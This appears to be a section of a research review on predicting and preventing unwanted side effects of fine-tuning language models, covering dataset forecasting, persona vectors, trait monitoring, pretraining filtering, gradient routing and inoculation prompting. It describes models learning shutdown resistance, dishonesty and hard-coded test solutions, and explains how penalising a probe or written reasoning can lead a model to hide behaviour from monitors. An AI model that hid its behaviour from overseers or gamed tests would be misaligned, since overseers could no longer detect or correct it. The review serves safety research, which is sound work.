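The simplest way to forecast a side effect is to read the dataset. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to find datasets that look ordinary but change how Qwen3-1.7B, a small post-trained model, behaves on unrelated prompts. The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, which increased one or more of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth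 century. One dataset of everyday questions and answers led the model to apologise repeatedly when criticised.

Twenty-one machine learning researchers each read eight datasets and chose the behaviour they thought each dataset would cause. They were right 63 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because many datasets increased several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 percent on the same datasets, but this overstates how well it predicted their effects. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets increased. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 percent, the researchers 21 percent and chance 12.5 percent.

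These readers knew that each dataset had some effect and only had to say which, but a developer usually doesn't know whether there will be one. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this harder problem, predicting whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy, more than harmless data would. This happened in about 22 percent of the test cases. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

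Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting up the task. An AI agent reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any corrupting patterns. Another model then scores how coherently those patterns push towards each kind of failure. A logistic regression combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often that failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the target model already shows it. The regression's AUROC was 0.801 on models and datasets not used to fit it.

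The regression relied far more on the highest score for any failure than on the score for the failure being predicted, so the forecast depends more on how corrupting the data are overall than on which failure they resemble. The fourth number, the model's rate of misbehaviour before training, had an AUROC of only 0.41 by itself. Testing how often a model already misbehaves is apparently a poor way to predict whether a dataset will make it worse. Chen and colleagues measured all these failures with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for open conversation.

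### Persona vectors and persona features

A reader has nothing to go on when the trait leaves no visible sign in the data, but the model's activations may still register it. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, used them to predict changes in character as well as to monitor and reduce them. To score a dataset, a researcher runs the model, before any fine-tuning, on each prompt $x_i$ with the training answer $y_i$, and again with the answer $y'_i$ that the model would have given itself. The score is the average difference along the persona vector v:

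$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y'_i)\big)\cdot v$$

Here h is the average activation over the answer, and v has length one. Suppose the training answers average 3 along a vector for malice and the model's own answers average 1. The score is 2, and training should push the model towards malice. If the model's own answers also average 3, the score is 0, and the data should teach the model nothing new about that trait. The shortcut that Kowal and colleagues tested leaves out this comparison. The sign of the score predicts the direction of change, but predicting the rate of bad answers also requires results from earlier fine-tuning runs. The method can predict changes only in traits for which somebody has made a vector.

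Comparing gradients before fine-tuning can also predict how traits interact. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) used this method to find an asymmetry between the vectors for "evil" and sycophancy. This asymmetry correctly predicted the results of preventative steering, which adds a vector during training to stop the model from learning a trait. The evil vector protected against both traits, while the sycophancy vector protected only against sycophancy.

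In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for the source of emergent misalignment. According to Zhang and colleagues, they took features from a pretrained model and examined which persona features became more prominent in models that narrow fine-tuning had misaligned. This is encouraging for early diagnosis because it suggests that the relevant features exist before fine-tuning. However, the researchers identified the important features by examining models that were already misaligned. To forecast a new dataset's effects, a developer would have to use those features to score the dataset before training on it. Zhang and colleagues also caution that persona explanations may describe a correlation more than a mechanism.

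### Data2Behavior

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to do without a vector for each trait. Their task, Data2Behavior, is to predict unintended behaviour from a dataset and an untrained copy of the model. They run the model on n training examples and average the activations at the last token of each, layer by layer:

$$m^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

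This average is the dataset's signature. They then ask the model test questions and add the signature to its activations a at every layer:

$$\tilde{a}^{(\ell)} = a^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, m^{(\ell)}$$

The predicted rate is how often the steered model shows the behaviour, such as how often it answers "panda" when asked for its favourite animal.

They prepared four datasets biased towards pandas, Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or New York City, and had people and language models remove every example that seemed related to the bias. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o both failed to detect the biases. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, in percent, with changes in percentage points.

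| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | −72.4 |

The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in three of the four cases. Its predictions were close to the actual size in two, but this may be luck. All its predictions lie between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89, so the predictions are almost useless for estimating size. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted a panda rate of 23.2 percent, but the actual rate was 63.4 percent.

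In the New York case, where the method failed, fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the rate, from 75.8 to 0.8 percent. The biased data left the rate 2.6 points higher than this control did. The method may therefore have detected the right bias in the data but missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning in general. The forecast was still badly wrong for a developer who wants to know how the finished model will behave.

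The choice of α is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a forecaster would not know which result was best. With 32 examples from the Reagan data, values of 1, 2 and 3 gave predicted rates of 18.8, 21.4 and 3.2 percent. The starting rate was 9.4 percent, so a forecaster who chose α = 3 would have predicted a fall. Large values push the activations so far that the model writes repetitive nonsense. A usable method would need a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the largest value at which the text remains coherent.

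Wang and colleagues also treated changes in the results for ordinary data as no change if they fell below a threshold, which varied by model and task. Their table therefore lists the panda rate after ordinary fine-tuning as 13.4 percent, the same as before. This makes the control look steadier than it was, which matters because preferences are known to drift during such training.

They also predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe responses to attack prompts, starting from 40.75 percent.

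| Fine-tuning data | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | +6.5 | +1.1 |
| Instructions without safety topics | +11.4 | +4.1 |
| Secure code | +4.3 | +7.1 |
| Insecure code | +4.1 | +4.7 |

All four forecasts have the right direction, but a developer using them to choose the safest dataset would have picked one of the two worst. For the instructions with safety topics, subtracting the signature raised the unsafe rate to 48.0 percent, slightly higher than adding it did. If the signature represented what the model would learn, subtracting it should have lowered the rate.

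The experiments also did not test the method on a true base model or a realistic dataset. All three models were already post-trained, although the paper calls them "base" models because they had not yet received the experiment's own fine-tuning. Every example in each biased dataset came from the same biased source. Four examples were enough to predict a rise for Reagan, but real datasets are less uniform. If only one example in a hundred carried the bias, averaging would shrink its contribution to the signature a hundredfold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it for later work.

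### Which questions will get harmful answers?

Emergent misalignment affects some questions far more than others, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether activations from before fine-tuning could predict which ones. They recorded the last-layer activation for each test question and measured how strongly it extended along 150 random directions. From these 150 numbers, they used a linear regression with an L1 penalty to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. They did this with activations from both the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned model they later fine-tuned. The table gives the percentage of variance explained on questions left out of the regression. Each range covers two ways of summarising a question, by its last token or by the average over its tokens.

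| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 ordinary questions | 41–44 | 39–44 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 harmful requests | 46–48 | 49–52 |
| Insecure code | 320 harmful requests | 27–32 | 22–38 |

The pretrained model's activations predicted the later scores about as well as the instruction-tuned model's did, so whatever they capture was already present before post-training. They also predicted the scores better than the pretrained model's behaviour did. The harmlessness of its own answers had an average correlation of 0.30 with the later scores, or about 9 percent of the variance. On one question about being fed up with a husband, the pretrained model averaged 68, while the model trained on insecure code averaged 94.

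However, the regression had to learn from the scores of a model that was already misaligned, so it could not forecast the effect of a new dataset, though it could spare a developer from testing thousands of further questions on that model. The activations may also only identify the topic of each question. Some topics invite harmful answers more than others, and a program that read only the text of the questions might predict the scores just as well. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with shuffled scores, which rules out chance but not this explanation. They also point out that if the earlier model alone determined the outcome, every dataset would lead to misaligned answers to the same questions and to the same degree, which does not happen.

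### Monitoring traits during fine-tuning

A warning can also come after training has started, as long as it arrives early enough to stop the run. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem and colleagues fixed seven directions before fine-tuning began: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted these from four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using contrasting system prompts. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction $d_j$:

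$$\Delta s_j = (\bar{h}_{\text{now}} - \bar{h}_{\text{start}}) \cdot d_j$$

The seven numbers are useful only after calibration. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues carried out 12 fine-tuning runs on four datasets and fitted a regression that predicts the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They then tested this monitor on three new datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. Across 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning at or before the first checkpoint that exceeded the 6 percent threshold.

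Those 468 checkpoints come from only three datasets, one of which was the sinister numbers that never caused misalignment, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. The result on harmless drift is more convincing. Ordinary fine-tuning also moves a model along these directions. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on school mathematics moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Distance was not a sufficient guide to misalignment either. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but 4 percent of one model's answers were misaligned and 29 percent of the other's. The full set of seven numbers distinguished the two runs.

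The calibration may not hold for other kinds of training. Most of these runs trained small LoRA adapters. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the drift reached full size within ten steps, so its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed.

### Would a trial run be simpler?

A trial run trains a copy of the model on the dataset and tests the result. It directly measures the direction and size of a change, so other methods are worth using only if they need fewer resources or reveal something the trial misses.

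Predicting a dataset's effects can save little time compared with fine-tuning on it. On a single A100 processor, Wang and colleagues needed 7 to 8 minutes to make a prediction for Qwen3-14B and 28 to 42 minutes to fine-tune it. For Gemma 3 12B, prediction took 11 to 12 minutes and fine-tuning took 94 to 123 minutes. A developer with one dataset of this size would do better to fine-tune the model and examine the result, which would have shown both the increase for Reagan and the decrease for New York. Prediction makes more sense for someone comparing hundreds of datasets or planning to train a much larger model.

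A trial on a smaller model takes even less compute. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on each of their datasets, and 72 percent of the datasets had a significant effect on the intended behaviour in all five. In Qwen3-14B, which is eight times the size of the model used in the search, 82 percent did. Among the datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors guessed, only 53 percent carried over to all five models, so small trials are least reliable for the effects that people reading the data are most likely to miss. The experiment also started from effects found in the small model, so it did not measure how often a large model would develop a side effect that the small one never showed.

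Even repeated runs on the same model can produce different side effects. Some of these side effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained again. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew as the model fitted the training data more closely, so a trial that stops well before reaching the planned training loss could miss misalignment that would appear later. A trait monitor could help by detecting a dangerous trend before the model's answers change.

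A trial's larger weakness is that it reveals only the behaviours somebody tests for. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic had completed the full training run but didn't discover the problem until after it released the model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, offer one way to decide what to test. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public repository, measured how each had changed in 13 safety categories, and trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. The add-on also worked to some extent on models and categories outside its training data. A developer could use it after a trial run to choose which behaviours to examine more closely.

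Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between forecasts and trial runs in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron 3 Super on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, one trait at a time, and measured the effect on the other 23. Some side effects were unwelcome. For instance, training for cooperation made the models more willing to carry out harmful requests. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the observed side effects. This measures how well the forecast ordered the effects, regardless of their exact size.

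| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Eight examples of the trait in the prompt (base model) | 0.67 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| Eight examples of the trait in the prompt (instruction-tuned Qwen) | 0.16 |

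Trial runs on other models gave the best predictions, perhaps partly because two of the three models are versions of the same one. This seems to conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose forecaster read the data and beat language models that could see the outcomes for weaker models. But that forecaster had learned from the outcomes of many earlier fine-tuning runs, while Claude had only a description of Hunter's experiment. In both studies, a language model forecasting from reading alone did poorly.

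The base model result is the most useful for diagnosis before fine-tuning. Putting eight examples in the base model's prompt predicted the side effects of training almost as well as fine-tuning other models did, and far better than prompting the instruction-tuned version. A base model may treat the examples as evidence about which character to continue writing, much as it would during training, while an instruction-tuned model keeps more of its usual character. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a developer could get a reasonable forecast by prompting a base model, and a method that reads activations would be worth the extra effort only if it predicted better.

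## How can a diagnosis change the training that follows?

A developer who finds or predicts a fault in a base model can change the pretraining data, change the fine-tuning or start from another base model. Filtering the pretraining data works well against dangerous knowledge and resists later tampering, but it works poorly against faults of character. Changes to fine-tuning cost much less, and several of them don't require access to the model's activations. Training the model directly against the detector that found the fault can hide the fault instead of removing it.

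### Filtering pretraining text

If a model should not know something, the developer can remove text about it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. More than 90 percent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that matched the list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

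Researchers trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. When the models had to score each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than guessing on the dangerous topics, and their other abilities showed no measurable loss. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing post-training safeguards.

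The main alternative tested was circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics. At first it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the suppression. Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained the missing facts, because the filtered models could still use them. Neither method alone nor the two together withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with facts in the prompt.

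Removing whole documents also discards harmless sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their labels came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 2 9B. They picked 600 features with medical descriptions, marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the marks to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. An SAE is too slow to run on a whole corpus, so they trained a probe on a much smaller model to reproduce the labels. Doubts about whether SAEs find a model's own features matter less here, because anyone can compare the labels with the text.

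They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Scores fell to near chance on two medical exams and dropped slightly in biology, but did not drop in other subjects. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

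Contrary to one objection to filtering, a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused medical and ordinary requests almost equally often. Probes on the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different branches of medicine.

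Filtering works much less well against toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn these tendencies from almost any kind of text. In earlier studies, models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to provoke after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text.

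### Changing what the corpus says about AI

For faults of character, adding text may work better than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI teach a model how an AI behaves. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the text was added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

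| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The other questions are the better test, because no synthetic documents covered them. Adding good examples helped far more than filtering, which had flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. The gain lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent, depending on when the documents were added. Most of the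 benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last 1 percent of training, so a developer can use this method on an existing base model.

The model trained on documents about misaligned AI was the most misaligned of the four base models, but after post-training it was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. A developer who compared only the base models would have ranked those two in the wrong order. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

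In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how easily fine-tuning can override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness or by price. They trained the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, taught it to follow instructions, and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both rules gave the same answer. On new cases where the rules disagreed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured price over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally, so interviewing them would not have revealed the difference.

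The task is artificial, and most conditions had only one training run. Still, the two studies are compatible, because the post-training data in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly concerned other kinds of harm and little of it contradicted the added documents. A developer who changes the pretraining text therefore also has to look for fine-tuning examples that contradict it.

### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the unwanted text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced gradient routing, which is less sensitive to missed examples. This method controls which parts of a network learn from which text, so a developer can later delete the parts that hold the unwanted knowledge.

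Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic. On text labelled as belonging to that topic, the whole network makes predictions but only the reserved weights change:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{reserved}} = -\eta\,\nabla L, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{rest}} = 0$$

On text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved parts off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. On unlabelled text, the whole network trains normally. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved parts to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved parts have already specialised in the topic, so unlabelled text about it changes mostly those parts.

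Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text, but it needed about 6 percent more computation to reach that level. The removal was about as hard to reverse as filtering. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU.

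Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive topic its own small removable module. If $E_1$ is the main feed-forward block and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. A trusted virologist could use the model with the virology module on, while other users get it with the module off. With filtering, five such versions would take five pretraining runs.

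Roland and colleagues measured what share of its training an ordinary model would need to predict the removed text as well as each model did. With half the labels missing, this share was 60 percent for the modular model and 85 percent for a filtered model. A simpler design, adding a separate LoRA adapter for each topic to a filtered model, did as well as the modules when every label was present but also reached 85 percent when half were missing. The tests covered models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the researchers do not know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation.

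Gradient routing avoids much of the work of circuit analysis because the developer decides in advance which parts of the model will store the knowledge. But it has to be applied during pretraining, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished base model.

### Removing examples from the fine-tuning data

Most developers can change only the fine-tuning. If a few fine-tuning examples cause the fault, the simplest remedy is to delete them. Developers can find these examples by using attribution scores or persona-vector scores, or by reading the data.

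Deleting most of the harmful examples may not be enough. Suppose a fifth of a dataset is harmful and a filter removes nine tenths of the harmful examples and nothing else. About 2.4 percent of the remaining examples are still harmful, slightly more than the share that reversed the model's behaviour in the charter experiment. That experiment is close to a worst case, since its other examples did not favour either rule. In a dataset with many clear examples of good behaviour, it should take a larger share of harmful examples to reverse the model's behaviour.

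Deleting examples does not work when the model learns both a useful skill and a fault from them. The next three remedies keep the examples and change what the model learns.

### Adding or removing a direction during fine-tuning

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced with persona vectors in 2025, adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this removes the need for the model itself to shift in that direction. Suppose the training answers require an activation of 3 along the vector for malice, and the model produces 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply the missing 2. If the developer adds 2 at every step, the weights don't have to change in that way. When the developer stops adding it after training, the activation returns to 1.

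The remedy requires a vector for the right trait. The sycophancy vector, for example, gave no protection against malice. Developers can instead subtract the vector from the finished model whenever it runs. This needs no retraining, but the learned fault stays in the weights, so they have to keep correcting for it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes a direction instead of adding one. At each training step, the program deletes the part of the activation that lies along an unwanted direction v of length one:

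$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Later layers see only $\tilde{h}$, so moving h along v cannot change the loss at that point. The gradient that reaches h through this step therefore has no component along v:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{h}} - \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{h}} \cdot v\right) v$$

The model has to fit the training data some other way. Once training ends, the developer stops removing the direction.

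According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and balanced alignment and performance better than the alternatives in that test. But CAFT needed SAEs for each model and people to interpret their features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends first trying early stopping, which is simpler and requires no SAE. The developer saves checkpoints during fine-tuning and uses one from before the misalignment appears.

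### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt instead of the activations. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on GPT-4.1, which had already been trained as an assistant, by fine-tuning it on Spanish answers in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but answered later questions in English.

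They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The usual training loss supports this idea because a token the model already expects produces a smaller gradient. If the instruction raises the token's probability p from 0.1 to 0.9, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the example changes the weights much less.

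Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. On GPT-4.1-mini, the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 20 percent to 3 percent. The instruction has to describe the behaviour; a similar one that mentioned writing code but not errors had no protective effect.

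In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a true base model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. Every inoculation they tried led to more correct solutions than the simpler remedy of training normally and asking for a general solution when using the model. On clean data, inoculation did not significantly harm the intended skills, but it made the base model worse at following instructions after training on replies from Reddit.

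Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the behaviour. This worked fairly well for instruction-tuned models but failed for the base model, which produced no hard-coded solutions under any of the instructions. One of the best inoculations was an example of a hard-coded solution in the prompt. This fits Hunter and colleagues' finding that examples in a base model's prompt predict the effects of training.

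Inoculation can leave the fault in place under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, after inoculated training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers even with benign instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that restoring the original instruction can also bring the misalignment back. A developer who tests only the default prompt would overestimate how well inoculation worked.

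Other changes to the training data can work as well as inoculation prompting. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mixing a model's descriptions of itself into the training data worked better than inoculation or ordinary harmless data. The test used GPT-4.1 and a dataset of unpopular artistic tastes, and the largest mixture added 50 percent more examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, misalignment on similar questions was 21 percent, compared with 49 percent without the treatment. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced misalignment further on those questions and did about as well on others.

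### Choosing another base model

A developer who cannot repair a base model can fine-tune a different one. This makes the most sense when the fault varies greatly between models and fine-tuning rarely repairs it, as with under-trained tokens.

For faults that fine-tuning brings out, running the same trial on each candidate model is a better comparison than measuring how much each one misbehaves beforehand. The results of *Alignment Forecasting* suggest that the model that misbehaves least before fine-tuning is not necessarily the safest choice. Changing models also means rebuilding the probes, SAEs and persona vectors made for the old one.

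Of all these responses, only two always depend on the model's internals:

| Response | What the developer needs | Internal diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining text | A way to recognise the topic | Not needed, though SAE features can supply labels |
| Adding documents about AI | A description of good behaviour | Not needed |
| Gradient routing | Topic labels for part of the text | Not needed |
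| Removing fine-tuning examples | A way to rank or read the examples | Optional |
| Preventative steering | A vector for the trait | Needed |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions for the unwanted concepts | Needed |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait | Not needed |
| Another base model | The same trial on each candidate | Not needed |

An internal diagnosis can still help with the others by showing which trait to describe or which data to examine. For example, one helped trace Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to badly translated examples.

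### Training against the detector

If a probe detects a fault, a developer may be tempted to penalise the model whenever the probe fires. If p is the probe's output and β sets the size of the penalty, training would minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta p$$

Training can lower p by removing the behaviour or by moving its representation to a part of the activation that the probe does not read. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the probe reads only the first, while later layers use the sum of both. Training can change the activation from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The probe's reading falls from 3 to 0, but the sum is still 3, so the behaviour continues.

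Google saw a similar problem when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, October 2026). The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

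That case involves text, so it supports the argument about probes only by analogy. Experiments on activations do show that a probe's signal and a model's behaviour can diverge, as they did in the bracket-sequence transformers and in Gaperon-8B, the base model with a backdoor. Nobody had trained those models against a probe, and a penalty would create an incentive to widen such gaps.

The remedies above carry this risk to different degrees. CAFT blocks one direction, so the model may learn the same trait along another. Preventative steering does not reward the model for hiding the trait, but the vector it uses is no longer an independent test of the result. Deleting examples that a probe flags puts less pressure on the model, because no gradient passes through the probe, but examples the probe cannot recognise stay in the training data.

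Repeating a repair until a model passes the detector can let faulty models through, even without a penalty. Suppose nine out of ten repairs fail, and the detector passes every good model but misses one faulty model in ten. Of 100 repaired models, ten are good and pass, and nine of the 90 faulty ones also pass, so almost half of the models that pass are faulty. A developer therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and check the result with a second detector that was not used during them.

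### An illustration: fine-tuning for medical questions

The following case and its results are invented, but the methods are real. A team plans to fine-tune the base version of Olmo 3 7B on 20,000 medical questions with answers. The team first confirms that the model has enough medical knowledge, since a model whose developers had filtered biology or medicine from its training data would be a bad starting point. The team then lists the faults it suspects.

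| Suspected fault | Test | Causal check |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names with under-trained tokens | Rank tokens by their weights and ask the model to repeat the suspicious ones | Spell the same names with other tokens and see whether the errors stop |
| Invented facts about unfamiliar drugs | Ask about real and made-up drugs, and train a probe to separate known from unknown names | Remove the probe's direction and compare the effect with removing random ones |
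| Dangerous advice that spreads to other topics | Score the training answers along a persona vector for malice, and have doctors read the highest-scoring ones and a random sample | Fine-tune without the dangerous examples, then without the same number of random ones |
| Giving in to a patient who is wrong | Challenge correct answers before and after the trial run | Remove examples in which the assistant gives in, and repeat the trial |
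| Reciting patient records | Give the model the openings of records in the fine-tuning data | Remove some of the records, repeat the trial and test those openings again |

Tests of the base model cannot confirm or rule out the last three faults, because those faults depend on the planned training. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes little compute, so the team runs its trial on the full dataset until the model reaches the planned loss. It repeats the run with three random seeds. It also trains one copy on 20,000 ordinary questions, to measure the general effects of fine-tuning, and another on a public dataset of bad medical advice. The team cannot trust the tests if they find nothing wrong with the copy trained on bad advice.

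Before the trial, the team writes down its decision rule:

- A single dangerous answer to 300 new medical questions, in any of the three runs, means that the team must repair the data. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in one run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.
- If the model gives in to wrong objections over five percentage points more often than the copy trained on ordinary questions, the team must add examples in which the assistant politely keeps to a correct answer.
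- If the model invents facts about more than 5 percent of the made-up drugs, the team must add examples in which the assistant says it does not know.
- If it recites any patient record, the team must remove all identifiable records and train again.
- After two failed repairs, the team must try another base model.

The token test finds four faulty pieces of drug names, and the team adds a table of substitute spellings. In the trial, the model gives nine dangerous answers in its worst run but passes the other tests. The persona vector had flagged 500 training examples, and doctors judge 310 of them dangerous. Removing those 310 from the training data reduces the dangerous answers in the worst run to one, whereas removing 310 random examples instead leaves eight. The 310 dangerous examples therefore caused most of the dangerous answers, but the model still fails the rule without them.

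The doctors also read 500 random examples that the vector has not flagged and find two dangerous ones. At that rate, about 78 remain among the other 19,500. The team considers inoculation prompting but rejects it, since the dangerous examples teach nothing useful and the fault might return under another prompt. Instead, doctors review every answer that recommends a dose or tells a patient to stop a treatment, and remove another 70. The second repair passes all the tests on 300 previously unused questions.

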